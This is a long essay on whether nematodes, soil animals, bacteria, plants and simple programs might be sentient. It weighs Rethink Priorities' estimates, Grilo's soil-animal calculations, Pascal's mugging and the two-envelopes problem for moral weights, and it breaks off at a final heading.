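In 2019 the four members of Rethink Priorities' invertebrate team published their personal opinions on the sentience of 18 groups of organisms. The only nematode among them was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a common laboratory species. Marcus Davis put the chance that it is sentient below 1 percent, and Peter Hurford put it below 2 percent. Daniela Waldhorn considered the field too immature for numbers and answered "probably no" instead. Jason Schukraft thought the team shouldn't publish estimates at all. Davis warned readers that putting his figures straight into a cost-effectiveness analysis would be "probably foolhardy".

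In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy later translated Waldhorn's "probably no" into a range of 10 to 35 percent and gave the three assessors equal weight. The combined average was 7.8 percent. Almost all of it came from Waldhorn, the one assessor who had declined to give a number, since a third of the range's 22.5 percent midpoint is 7.5 percent. Duffy then adjusted for the worms' behaviour and physiology, which lowered the average to 6.8 percent. The median was only 0.4 percent, but an expected-value calculation uses the average.

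Replying to Grilo under *Debate*, Duffy called her reading of "probably no" an off-the-cuff judgment and asked people not to treat it as Rethink Priorities' view. She noted that the other two assessors had given less than 1 or 2 percent, and said that numbers lower than 6.8 percent seemed more appropriate to her. She also said the method was unsuitable for organisms without a complex brain or nervous system. Later, she put the probability much closer to zero, low enough that she regarded the argument as a Pascal's mugging, but she would not name a figure.

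Grilo reasonably asked why the same method was good enough for silkworms, which came out at 8.2 percent. Nobody on the 2019 team had assessed silkworms, so Duffy gave them the starting distribution for earthworms, which Waldhorn, as with nematodes, had put under "probably no". Silkworms and nematodes ended up with similar numbers largely because both estimates started from that judgment, so the similarity is not evidence that they are equally likely to feel pain. Grilo's own welfare range for nematodes is scaled from the silkworm figure, so his results share this weakness.

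Duffy explained that Bob Fischer, who led the welfare-range project, had considered adult insects such as bees the borderline cases. Fischer had included larvae to see what the model implied, and the book that followed covers fewer species. This is awkward for Rethink Priorities, which does worry about farmed insect larvae. Grilo pressed for a precise criterion for where the method stops applying but did not get one.

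### Accepting the ranges without maximising

Fischer himself replied more generally that people can use the welfare ranges without maximising expected value. He assumed that many already refuse to maximise it, to avoid Pascal's mugging. Such a person can agree that the expected effect on nematodes is very large without being obliged, by their own standards, to care much about it. Fischer added that his team had built the models to compare animals for which there was already good evidence of sentience, and that nobody should apply them below some threshold of plausibility.

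Grilo answered that his conclusion does not require full commitment to maximising expected welfare. When one effect is thousands of times larger than another, giving that theory a weight of 10 percent is enough for the larger effect to dominate. Duffy objected that this way of combining moral theories lets the one with the largest numbers determine the result. He argued that someone who has rejected expected value because of the mugger has no reason to accept the same kind of calculation across moral theories.

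Her objection seems right, but it defends Rethink Priorities only if the credence in nematode sentience is tiny. Laing puts that credence below 0.01 percent and ignores nematode sentience for that reason, but he said he wouldn't call it a mugging if he believed the 6.8 percent.

Fischer also mentioned a practical reason for leaving the smallest animals aside, which is that any realistic plan to help them may have to start with victories for larger ones. Grilo asked whether anyone would find this plausible if nematodes were sentient and other animals were not. Perhaps not, but the plan depends on what people are willing to care about, which Grilo's hypothetical leaves out.

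### How far the credence can fall

In *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (2025), Grilo calculated that producing 100 grams of chicken harms the birds by 0.00593 QALYs and takes about 1.2 square metres of feed crops for a year. If those crops replace temperate grassland, they prevent 6.16 million years of soil-animal life, which he valued at 28.5 QALYs. This is about 4,810 times the harm to the chickens, so his figure for soil animals could be thousands of times too high and still exceed that harm.

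The harm to the chickens outweighs the effect on soil animals only if the latter is below about 0.02 percent of Grilo's estimate. If only the credence changes, it has to fall from 6.8 percent to about 0.0014 percent, or one in 71,000. Grilo preferred to split the reduction between the credence and the welfare range. Each could fall to 1.44 percent of its assumed value, which would put the credence at about one in a thousand.

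The same calculation gives a break-even credence for his other results, again starting from 6.8 percent and assuming that the credences for all the soil animals fall together.

| Action | Effect on soil animals as a multiple of the effect on people or farmed animals | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 28.2 | 1 in 415 |
| Campaigns for meat chickens | 444 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Producing chicken meat | 4,810 | 1 in 71,000 |
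| GiveWell's top charities | 87,600 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Buying beef | 1.82 million | 1 in 27 million |

Lowering the probability of sentience from 6.8 percent to 1 or 2 percent changes none of these comparisons. At one in a thousand, cage-free campaigns are the only intervention whose estimated effect is again mainly on chickens. Duffy's correction therefore matters less for the ranking than it first seems, unless "much closer to zero" means something like one in a million.

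Excluding nematodes would not be enough either, because mites and springtails make up about 8 percent of the chicken-meat effect, and 8 percent of 4,810 is still more than 380. Mites and springtails have thousands of neurons, and St Jules tentatively puts them on the same level as the farmed insect larvae that some charities already try to help.

### What a worm with 302 neurons can do

Almost everything known about nematode behaviour comes from *C. elegans*. An adult has fewer than 1,000 body cells, 302 of which are neurons. *Repurposing the Killing Machine* recounts that the worm's nervous system was the first that biologists mapped down to individual connections. The map has not shown whether the worm feels anything, but its behaviour is more flexible than researchers once expected.

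In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) describe giving electric shocks to worms feeding on a patch of bacteria. The worms sped up to two or three times their normal pace and left the food. They kept this up for more than a minute after a five-second shock, so the current was not just driving their muscles. The response also varied with the shock's strength. The researchers suggest that the worms may be in a state akin to fear, because the response shows persistence, scaling and negative valence (a tendency to avoid the cause), three of four features that some biologists use to identify emotions in animals.

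Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing a behavioral state*, found that worms add up unpleasant stimuli over several minutes and change their behaviour in proportion. Separate groups of neurons work in parallel to control different parts of this change, such as faster movement and a stronger reaction to the next stimulus. These results are consistent with a lasting bad mood, but also with a few timers that each adjust one reflex.

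Worms can also reverse their preferences. In *cGMP signaling regulates context-dependent sensory valence in C. elegans*, Frausto, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report that well-fed worms avoid carbon dioxide, but starved worms and well-fed worms raised in high concentrations of the gas are attracted to it. They call this a change of "valence", meaning attraction or repulsion, which need not involve any feeling.

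Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such findings. Andrews (2024), as quoted in an online discussion of the review *The conscious nematode*, applies the eight criteria of the precautionary framework that Fischer and colleagues examined and finds that nematodes clearly meet four. They have receptors for harmful stimuli and brain regions that integrate information, morphine dulls their response to heat, and they learn by association. Under the framework, meeting four criteria counts as substantial evidence of sentience. Hungry nematodes will also cross a noxious barrier to reach food, but Jonathan Birch and his colleagues, who devised the criteria, suspect that one reflex is merely suppressing another.

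Elizabeth Irvine used similar evidence in 2020 to reach the opposite conclusion. She assumes that *C. elegans* is not conscious and infers that criteria it meets so easily must be poor. Neither argument can refute the other, because each relies on a premise that the other side disputes.

Davis's experience on the Rethink Priorities team somewhat supports Irvine's side. He was most surprised to read how widespread conditioned learning is. Single-celled organisms show forms of it, and so does the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine, so he stopped treating it as much evidence of sentience. Waldhorn likewise judged the worm's reactions simple and highly stereotyped, though she wrote before the shock experiments. *The conscious nematode* itself lists selective attention as "not known", and *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) classes the worm as "presentient", between organisms that merely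 sense and animals that feel.

This evidence makes a probability of zero hard to defend, but it does not help much in choosing between 5 percent and 0.1 percent. An estimate for *C. elegans* also cannot be assumed to apply to soil nematodes in general, which are usually other species and often juveniles with fewer neurons. Davis advised against extending his estimates even to other species in the same genus.

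### How much a nematode could feel

If an experiment proved that nematodes are sentient, the credence would rise from, say, 1 percent to 100 percent, and their expected welfare would increase a hundredfold. That is less than the 270-fold gap between the two curves Grilo used for the welfare range.

Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, argues that the main question in comparing simple animals with complex ones is the size of the welfare range. Someone could be certain that shrimp and insects feel pain and still believe that the pain is too slight for the animals' numbers to make up for it. Buhler doesn't defend that view, but thinks that people who put larger animals first need to justify their views on welfare ranges just as much as their opponents do.

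The disagreement is about what makes a feeling intense. If pain is a physical quantity that grows with the amount of brain activity, then the worm's 302 neurons can produce very little of it compared with the human brain's 86 billion. Functionalists think pain is bad because of its role in a mind, for instance how completely it takes over the animal's attention. A very simple animal may not have a mind in which anything could play that role. But if it does, its pain might fill its attention as fully as ours does, and its welfare range could be close to a human's. On this view, the small number of neurons is a much stronger reason to doubt that the worm feels anything than to think that it feels only slightly.

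Even a modest chance that functionalists are right has a large effect on the average. Fischer's book gives a 10 percent weight to a model in which every sentient animal has the same welfare range as a human. Any animal the book's method covers therefore has a range of at least 0.1 relative to a human's if it is sentient. Fischer and Duffy say this floor should not be applied to nematodes. If it were, a one in 15,000 credence that they are sentient would be enough to reproduce Grilo's estimate of 6.68 × 10^-6. To show that his models don't guarantee high numbers, Fischer calculated an example with a 0.5 percent credence and got 0.00027. Grilo pointed out that this was about 40 times Grilo's own estimate.

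Grilo also objects to the 10 percent weight, but because it might be far too high for a model that ignores the number of neurons. The weights seem close to arbitrary to him. He has also said that he is much more uncertain about how much nematodes would feel if they were sentient than about whether they are. Buhler's point applies especially to Grilo's results, because they depend on a range for an animal well outside the set that anyone has tried to measure.

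### The revised estimates

In August 2025, in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, Grilo replaced his two curves with one formula. It calculates an animal's welfare range, relative to a human's, by dividing its number of neurons by the human number and raising the result to a chosen power. With a power of 0, every animal has the same range as a human, and with a power of 1, the range is proportional to the number of neurons. A power of about 0.19 comes closest to the estimates in Fischer's book, and gives an adult *C. elegans* about one fortieth of a human's range. A power of 0.5 gives it about 1/17,000 of a human's range, and a power of 1 gives it about 1/285,000,000.

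He also assumed less miserable lives, at -25 percent instead of -67 percent, and added ants and termites. The results below show how many times larger the benefit to soil animals would be than the benefit to the people, chickens or cows.

| Action | Power of 0.19 | Power of 0.5 | Power of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 77,800 | 1,150 | 1.48 |
| Campaigns for meat chickens | 1.22 million | 18,000 | 23.3 |
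| GiveWell's top charities | 263 million | 610,000 | 41.5 |
| Buying beef | 4.92 billion | 32.4 million | 12,100 |

In August he preferred a power of 0.5, which made his figure for GiveWell's charities seven times as large as it had been in July. He later changed his preferred power to 1, and the figure dropped from 610,000 to 41.5. He now thinks every power from 0 to 2 is reasonable, which would put the multiple anywhere from about a hundred-thousandth to 10.9 billion. He says soil animals might be negligible or might be all that matters.

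With a multiple of 41.5, doubts about sentience matter again, because a reduction as large as the one from 6.8 percent to 0.1 percent would put the humans back ahead. The same reduction would not have been enough in July.

Ants and termites remain in the comparison even if every animal with fewer neurons than those in Fischer's book counts for nothing. Grilo estimates that ants have about 2.9 times as many neurons as shrimp, and termites about 1.2 times as many, so a donor who already gives to help shrimp can't easily dismiss effects on these insects. With a power of 0.19, GiveWell's charities still benefit ants and termites 83,600 times as much as they benefit people. Cage-free campaigns would harm them about 20 times as much as they help chickens, because he expected termites to be more common on the new farmland. He returned to the point in *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants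 and termites*, written for readers who had assumed that only nematodes, mites and springtails were at issue.

A more basic problem was uncertainty about how many soil animals live on each type of land. An ecologist who commented on *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* found it odd that Grilo's figures showed fewer soil animals in pasture than in cropland, since farmers plough cropland and spray it with insecticide. He added that researchers usually sample soil in summer, when animals are most abundant, and that corrections of this kind could change some of the estimates by a factor of ten or more. The nematode densities were especially uncertain because Grilo had no convenient figures for nematodes per square metre in each type of habitat. He instead multiplied the numbers of mites and springtails in every habitat by 51.5, the worldwide ratio of nematodes to those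 animals.

He has since reviewed field studies comparing farmland with forest and grassland, and concluded that he doesn't know whether expanding farmland raises or lowers the number of nematodes. His rankings depended on the answer, as well as on whether nematodes' lives are good or bad. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident that farmland reduces nematode numbers and accepts the 58.7 percent chance that nematodes' lives are bad. If the two questions are independent, the probability that more farmland benefits nematodes is only about 53 percent.

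Grilo no longer recommends changing land use for the sake of soil animals. He knows of no programme backed by funders of this kind, including the electrical stunning of farmed shrimp, that reliably affects soil animals less than it affects its intended beneficiaries. He recommends funding research on invertebrate welfare through the Arthropoda Foundation. This is close to the conclusion Clatterbuck's ambiguity-averse donor reached, though Grilo still maximises expected welfare.

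### How charities and evaluators responded

Grilo had addressed *Debate* to four organisations: Rethink Priorities, the Animal Welfare Fund, Animal Charity Evaluators, and Ambitious Impact, which helps people start new charities. He asked them to count soil animals or explain why they don't.

Joey Savoie, the head of Ambitious Impact, told Grilo that the estimates were not robust enough to act on. Savoie cited Holden Karnofsky's argument that a rough estimate should change our beliefs only a little, however large the number it produces. Grilo accepts the principle but replies that people should change their beliefs more when those beliefs were guesses to begin with, and that nobody has a well-founded prior about nematodes. This is a good reply to someone who puts the effect at exactly zero. It is less helpful in deciding what to do, since combining a vague prior with a vague estimate still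 leaves us not knowing whether the effect is good or bad.

Savoie said in 2023 that Ambitious Impact considers effects on wild animals in everything it recommends. According to Grilo, as of July 2025 none of Ambitious Impact's public reports had covered these effects for programmes aimed at people or farmed animals. Animal Charity Evaluators said in June 2025 that it intended to publish a post on how farmed-animal programmes affect wild animals after finishing that year's evaluations.

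Rethink Priorities made the most definite change. On 28 July 2025 Fischer said it now stands behind only the estimates in the book, which leave out nematodes and some of the larvae in the original list. He has also said that a second version of the project, if funded, would probably combine the evidence into welfare ranges differently. Neither he nor Duffy accepted that the existing ranges commit their users to putting soil animals first.

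Several people in the discussion thought organisations had good reason to say nothing in public about nematodes. Laing warned that donors might distrust a charity that weighs microscopic worms against children, and that many people would find the comparison offensive. But he agreed with Grilo that an organisation that uses Rethink Priorities' numbers for other animals should explain to its readers why it leaves nematodes out, and said a single line would satisfy him.

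## Bacteria, plants and simple programs

Bacteria and archaea, which are single-celled organisms much like bacteria, outnumber nematodes in soil by about 600 million to one. In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Grilo (2025) extended his calculation beyond nematodes to include these microorganisms.

There is much less evidence for sentience in bacteria, plants and simple computer programs than in animals such as nematodes. A nematode has neurons, and experimenters can test how it responds to shocks, starvation or morphine. Bacteria, plants and simple programs have no neurons, and there is no agreement on which of their behaviors would be evidence of feeling. The case for counting them rests mostly on their huge numbers and a nonzero chance that they are sentient.

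### From ants to microbes

Sebo applies this reasoning to classical utilitarianism, which aims for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a million people who have a million units of pleasure each with two million who have 999,999 each. The larger population seems better. But if we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end with an immense number of people who have one unit each, and they still have the most pleasure in total. Parfit called it repugnant to prefer that population. Sebo replaces the barely happy people with ants and calls the result the rebugnant conclusion. If a population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a population of humans, a utilitarian should bring about the ant population, other things being equal.

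Pascal's bugging adds uncertainty about sentience to the rebugnant conclusion, which holds even if everyone is certain that ants are sentient. Sebo thinks it would be rash to give microbe sentience a probability of zero, because nobody can observe any mind but their own and microbes are conscious according to some theories. If microbes are sentient, each can feel at least a little, so a utilitarian who maximises expected value may have to put a large enough number of them before humans and insects.

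Sebo compares this problem to a bet on a vast future population, where the uncertainty is about whether the beings will ever exist rather than whether they are sentient. An action can involve both uncertainties. It might have only a minute chance of creating an enormous number of microbes in the distant future, each with a minute chance of being sentient, and still have the highest expected value.

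The arithmetic is the same, but we have some experience of how often promises come true and plans succeed, while nobody has ever confirmed or refuted a guess about whether a kind of microbe is sentient. We therefore have no track record to show whether people who say "one in a billion" are too confident or not confident enough.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory. Every moral theory has some consequences that seem wrong, and humans would probably find these two implausible even if they were correct, because we are biased in our own favour. This bias is a reason to distrust our reluctance to put microbes first, though it is not evidence that microbes feel anything.

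### How small the product has to be

Earth has around 10^30 bacteria and archaea, according to BioNumbers' *Number of cells of bacteria and archaea estimated to inhabit Earth*. Grilo assumes that a quarter of them, or 3 × 10^29, live in soil. *Biodiversity restated* cites 9.4 × 10^28 for soil, about a third of Grilo's figure, but the difference hardly matters in this comparison.

Soil microbes count for less than another group only if the credence in their sentience multiplied by their welfare range is smaller than that group's total divided by 3 × 10^29, the number of soil microbes. Totals in the table are in human equivalents, so one human counts as 1.

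| Group | Total | Soil microbes count for less if the product is below |
|---|---|---|
| All humans | 8.2 × 10^9 | 2.7 × 10^-20 |
| 10^19 insects, at a 10 percent credence and a millionth of the human range | 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^-18 |
| Soil nematodes, by Grilo's first estimate | 3.3 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^-14 |

If a microbe has a 0.000001 percent (10^-8) chance of being sentient, the figure Sebo tests, then humans have more total expected welfare than microbes only if a microbe's welfare range is less than one 370-billionth of a human's.

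In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik said he could not reasonably put the chance that bacteria are sentient below 10^-8, or the chance that he would then give each bacterium roughly the moral weight of a large animal below 10^-2. To be safe, he lowered the product from 10^-10 to 10^-12. Multiplied by an estimated 5 × 10^30 bacteria, this still gave 5 × 10^18, which is more than his estimate of the number of insects. At the same discount, a kilogram of rich soil, which can hold 10^13 bacteria, has as much expected weight as ten people.

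Tomasik gives no argument for stopping at 10^-8. That is about the chance of tossing 27 heads in a row, while 10^-25 is about the chance of tossing 83. Whether humans or bacteria take priority depends on the feeling that 10^-25 would be too confident, which may come from most people's inexperience with such small probabilities.

Grilo based his figures on Rethink Priorities' models. He assumed that the ratio of bacteria's probability of sentience to nematodes' was the same as the ratio of nematodes' to humans', so he squared the nematode probability of 6.8 percent to get 0.46 percent for bacteria. Two of the nine models had produced a welfare range for bacteria. He entered zero for the other seven and got an average of 0.0083. On these figures, the world's bacteria have 4.7 million billion times as much potential welfare as humanity.

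The range is so high because one of the two models counts 37 signs of pleasure or pain equally and takes no account of how simple the organism is. A 12.5 percent chance of showing one of them is enough for a range of about 0.003. Grilo considers the results far too high and offers them as a reason to be sceptical of the models. Fischer replied, as he had for nematodes, that the models don't extend to such organisms, and admitted that he had no precise cutoff.

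If welfare range were proportional to carbon content, dividing the same living matter into more cells would not increase the total, so the number of bacteria would matter much less. By Grilo's figures, bacteria contain 3,500 times as much carbon as nematodes, which contain a third as much as humans. All the bacteria on Earth would then have about 1,200 times humanity's welfare range, and humans would rank first at any credence in bacterial sentience below one in 1,200. Grilo guesses that small organisms have a larger range per gram than big ones, but has no measurements to support this. The ranking of humans and bacteria therefore depends on how welfare scales across a size difference of some 17 orders of magnitude, and no observations exist near the small end.

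The pace of life could matter too. Most bacteria and archaea live deep underground or under the seabed, where they divide once every 1,000 to 2,000 years, according to one very uncertain estimate. Tomasik suggests that any experiences they have may pass far more slowly than those of cells at the surface.

### What bacteria and plants do

Bacteria respond to their surroundings in ways that look purposeful. *Escherichia coli* swims towards food by comparing the current nutrient concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is falling, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. This involves a brief memory and something like a preference. Biologists can also explain it step by step through a handful of proteins, without mentioning feelings.

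Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use such cases to question the evidence for sentience in animals. Birch gives particular weight to signs that an animal represents the value of its options, as when a hermit crab tolerates a stronger shock to keep a better shell. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask whether a bacterium's membrane, which balances several threats to the cell at once, also represents those threats. If it does, representing threats is weak evidence of feeling, and if not, someone has to explain what the crab does differently.

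Plant sentience is more actively debated. Tomasik describes a parasitic vine that circles in the air until it picks up the scent of its preferred host, and roots that use chemical signals to avoid competing with their relatives. When aphids attack a leaf, an electrical signal travels to other leaves and starts their defences. Plants do all this without neurons, and Tomasik thinks people would find plant sentience much easier to believe if plants used neurons to do these things.

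Another argument for plant sentience comes from anaesthetics. *Plant cognition after Darwin* reports that plants are sensitive to them and likens this to experiments on fish and insects. But anaesthetics act on cell membranes and their channels, which plants and animals share. A drug that disrupts electrical signalling would stop a plant's responses whether or not the plant felt anything. The result is stronger evidence of sentience in fish, because the same drugs remove feeling in humans, whose nervous systems work in much the same way.

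*Plant emotion revisited* sets out the main claims for plant consciousness alongside replies by the biologist Jon Mallatt and his colleagues. They answer the claim that every living cell is conscious by arguing that non-conscious mechanisms can explain even complex cell behaviour. They also argue that pursuing goals cannot show that plants are conscious, because every organism does it. They add that plants' electrical signals differ fundamentally from those of animals because they rely on the transport of different ions. This last point seems the weakest, since it isn't clear why feeling should depend on which ions carry the current.

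Some papers attribute mental capacities to plants without treating those capacities as proof of consciousness. *Plant emotion revisited* proposes that plants have emotions that need not be conscious. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* describes plants as sensitive systems that integrate information, but says that neither cognition nor intelligence, as it uses the terms, implies conscious experience. If that is right, a plant could learn and solve problems without counting in an expected-welfare calculation.

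*G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings* suggests that plants may feel without thinking. A rooted organism has little use for navigation or complex memory, but much use for fine sensitivity to its surroundings. But sensitivity alone doesn't show feeling, since instruments can also be very sensitive. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* objects to treating the animal brain as the only possible basis for consciousness and proposes to measure how well a system's activity is coordinated over time. Such a measurement would be progress, but we couldn't choose the level at which feeling begins without already knowing whether some plants or other brainless things feel.

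The quarrel has also become personal. *Plant intelligence dux* attacks two critics as part of a "small group of highly conservative scientists" and disputes their account of what botanists believed more than a century ago. The hostility stems partly from *The Secret Life of Plants*, a bestseller that claimed plants like Beethoven and can read minds. *Plant cognition after Darwin* says the book left scientists biased against the whole subject. If so, good evidence is scarce partly because few people have looked for it, and its scarcity is a weaker reason for a very low credence than it would be after a long search.

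Numbers matter much less for plants than for bacteria. Grilo counts about 10^13 plants, or some 1,200 for each person, so they outweigh humanity only if credence times welfare range is above about one in 1,200. With his own figures, plants come to 3.5 percent of the human total. Anyone who gives plants a small credence can therefore leave humans in first place without any special rule for tiny probabilities. (Birch leaves plants off even his list of priorities for investigation.)

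It isn't obvious whether to count whole plants or their parts. Some defenders of plant consciousness locate it in the growing tips, and a tree has many. If plants averaged a thousand tips each, counting tips instead of plants would raise Grilo's estimate from 3.5 percent of the human total to 35 times that total. Tomasik wonders whether each leaf of a large plant should count for as much as a sprout.

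### Simple programs

The question of what to count is harder for software. Tomasik has argued for slight moral concern about reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. Animals also learn from reward and punishment, and he sees the difference as one of complexity. He makes a similar case for video game characters. A computer-controlled soldier pursues a goal, plans a route and retreats when injured. He thinks that if we care a great deal about animals that do these things, we should care a tiny bit about the soldier.

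Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention a chess program that weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board. It represents value and makes trade-offs, presumably without feeling anything. Evolution gives some reason to link an animal's behaviour with feelings like ours, but a game character retreats because a programmer wanted it to look afraid. In an interview for Sentientism's *Just How Big Should “The Moral Circle” Be?*, Sebo said that we can't trust behavioural evidence from AI systems the way we trust it from animals. He added that nothing could feel good or bad even to a conscious system unless its consciousness were connected in the right way to its ability to detect harm.

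The sign of a program's reward doesn't show whether its life is good or bad. Suppose a learner receives a reward between 0 and 10 at every step of a task that never ends. If the programmer subtracts 20 from every reward, all the rewards become negative, but the best way to behave stays the same. Calling the original program happy and the altered one miserable would attach great importance to an arbitrary choice of scale. It is unclear what other evidence would show whether the program's life is good or bad.

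Programs are just as hard to count. If a game displays a thousand soldiers but a single piece of code updates each in turn, that could count as one program or a thousand characters. The same problem arises when a reinforcement learner practises in a thousand copies of an environment at once, using one set of learned values. Running the same calculation on a second computer to check for errors might create a second subject or only repeat the first. Running it a hundred times faster might produce a hundred times as much experience per second, or might add none.

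Biologists who disagree about soil bacteria still agree on what one bacterium is. Programs are harder to count, because the unit could be a whole game, one soldier or one line of code. Changing the unit can change the count a thousandfold without any change in the machine. It also changes the credence, since each unit is a different candidate for sentience. Someone could lower the credence whenever they raised the count, keeping the product the same, but then the number of programs would not affect the result. Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long have proposed a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience as the threshold for giving an AI system some consideration, and few people would give a game character a higher chance than that.

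### Rocks and empty space

The argument from numbers isn't limited to living things or programs. Sebo told Sentientism that he had set out to defend concern for vertebrates, many invertebrates and some future AI systems. To his distress, his arguments committed him to possibly extending that concern to plants, fungi and microscopic organisms. He doesn't think we can dismiss particles either, because about 7 percent of professional philosophers accept or lean towards panpsychism.

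A kilogram of quartz contains about 3 × 10^25 atoms. Someone might have a 7 percent credence in panpsychism and think that, if it is true, there is a one-in-a-million chance that atoms have good or bad feelings. For that person, the quartz counts for more than a human unless each atom's welfare range is below about 5 × 10^-19 of a human's. In *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals*, Grilo says that even a Planck volume of empty space, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, has a probability of sentience above zero. A litre of vacuum contains more than 10^101 of these cubes. Humanity outweighs that litre only if the probability that a cube is sentient, multiplied by its welfare range, is below about 3 × 10^-92. No reasoning about sentience could be that precise.

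Sebo gives two reasons to doubt that particles have welfare. Particles might be conscious without anything being good or bad for them, and panpsychists still have to explain how tiny consciousnesses could combine into larger ones. Both reasons lower the probability that particles have it, but a larger number of particles can always make up for that.

Tomasik gives a better reply in a footnote. Whatever we turn a rock into will have about the same chance of sentience as the rock did. If atoms feel the same wherever they are, no action helps or harms any of them, however many there are. The reply fails if an atom's feelings depend on, say, its temperature, but nobody has proposed a reason to think that hot atoms are worse off than cold ones. The reply doesn't apply to bacteria because, as Tomasik points out, they are more likely to be sentient than the lifeless material they are made of, and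 people can increase or reduce their numbers.

### The two-envelopes problem

The calculations so far have all measured bacteria in human units. Tomasik came to think that this choice of unit can decide the result. He named the difficulty after a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. You pick one and may switch. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as yours, an average of 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should switch. But if you had picked the other envelope, you would have had the same reason to switch.

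Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* presents a version in which you can help either two elephants or one human. You give 50% credence to the view that all three count equally and 50% to the view that each elephant counts a quarter as much as the human, a figure based on an outdated count of elephant neurons. Measured in human units, the elephants together are worth 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so you should help them. Measured in units of the two elephants, the human is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human.

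The reversal is enormous for bacteria. Suppose we can spare either one human or 10^15 bacteria from harm, and we think two views are equally likely: that a bacterium has 10^-12 of a human's weight, or that it has 10^-20.

| Unit | What we are valuing | First view | Second view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | The human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human = 1 | The bacteria | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 500 |
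| Bacterium = 1 | The human | 10^12 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Bacterium = 1 | The bacteria | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The same probabilities and the same two views give opposite results depending on the unit. In human units the bacteria are worth 500 times as much as the human, while in bacterial units the human is worth 50,000 times as much as the bacteria.

Tomasik says the problem is solvable when the doubt is factual. Suppose we have decided that pleasure is the rate at which certain neurons fire, and we know the rate in humans but not in elephants. We can then average the possible elephant rates on a single scale. When the doubt is about what to value, each view has its own scale, and nothing determines how to convert between them. We could multiply every number in the neuron-counting view by 1,000 without changing any choice it recommends, yet the average would favour the human by about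 500 to 251. Tomasik would prefer to divide resources between the views by letting them bargain, as if each had a faction in a parliament.

This also limits the problem's force as an objection to Pascal's bugging. Tomasik accepts that the wager on bacteria can work if sentience is all or nothing and the only doubt is whether bacteria have it. The problem arises when we are unsure how much moral weight to give them.

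### Why fix the human

St Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for keeping the human unit fixed. We know how bad pain is from having it, and our own pain didn't become less important when scientists lowered their estimate of the neurons in a human brain from 100 billion to 86 billion. We don't know how far other animals have something like it, which he regards as a question of fact. Fixing the animal's value also leads to nonsense if the animal might have no value, because a human would then be worth infinitely many such animals.

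He doesn't claim that this removes every difficulty. We may be unsure whether a particular pain matters twice or half as much as a particular frustrated desire, which is a two-envelopes problem within a single human life. For those cases he suggests calculating separately from each starting point and combining the answers by another method, such as Tomasik's parliament.

Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, defends Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges in a similar way. Two fixed points are enough to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit, and the welfare ranges also have two. Zero is the value of not existing as a being with welfare, and one is the human capacity for welfare. Learning how human suffering compares with chicken suffering wouldn't change how much a migraine hurts, so new information about chickens should change only the number for chickens.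 Shiller grants that this assumes pleasure and pain are what matters, that we can know our own capacity for them by introspection, and that there is a fact about how much a chicken can feel. He also advises caution about species very distant from humans and would not simply extend the method to machines.

A commenter under *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* asked whether a sentient alien would object to the use of human units. It might, but using human units doesn't favour humans, because fixing one's own value tends to raise the average value of everyone else. In the elephant example, people who fix their own value end up helping the elephants, and elephants who did the same would end up helping the human.

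For bacteria, the best-defended choice of unit strengthens Pascal's bugging. If sentience is a matter of fact, we should measure welfare in human units, and then even a slight chance that bacteria have appreciable welfare dominates the expected value. The two-envelopes problem blocks this conclusion only if the doubt is about values, as Tomasik tends to think. In 2016 he added a note to his essay on bacteria calling its talk of a "probability of sentience" confused, because he had come to see many disagreements about consciousness as mostly ethical.

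### Sentience by degrees

Tomasik's own solution is to treat consciousness as a matter of degree instead of asking whether bacteria are sentient. He thinks no single added ability switches consciousness on. Even the boundary between water and steam, which people sometimes offer as a comparison, is less sharp than it looks, since some water evaporates below boiling point. He thinks our concern for an organism should fall as it gets simpler but never reach zero, so plants get a very small weight and bacteria a far smaller one. He would probably let vast numbers of bacteria be born and soon die to spare one mouse, or even one mosquito, the same fate.

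A small moral weight, like a small probability of sentience, is multiplied by the number of bacteria. For all 5 × 10^30 bacteria to count for less than humanity, each must have less than about 1.6 × 10^-21 of a human's weight. Tomasik keeps the weight low enough by caring more per gram about insects than about either humans or bacteria, because he sees an insect as an agent of its own and a bacterium as too simple to count for much. He admits that this is "a subtle and non-obvious stance to take" and that his intuitions may change. But he notes that most animal advocates hold a similar view, since they count a dog and a chicken equally, which gives the chicken more weight per gram, and give bacteria no weight.

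Tomasik seems to have chosen the weights to get the answer he wanted. On his view, this is less of a fault than choosing a probability that way would be, because the weights express what he cares about after reflection, and no hidden fact could prove them wrong. People who think that a bacterium either feels something or doesn't can't use this defence, because they still have to estimate the probability that it does.

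### What anyone could do for a microbe

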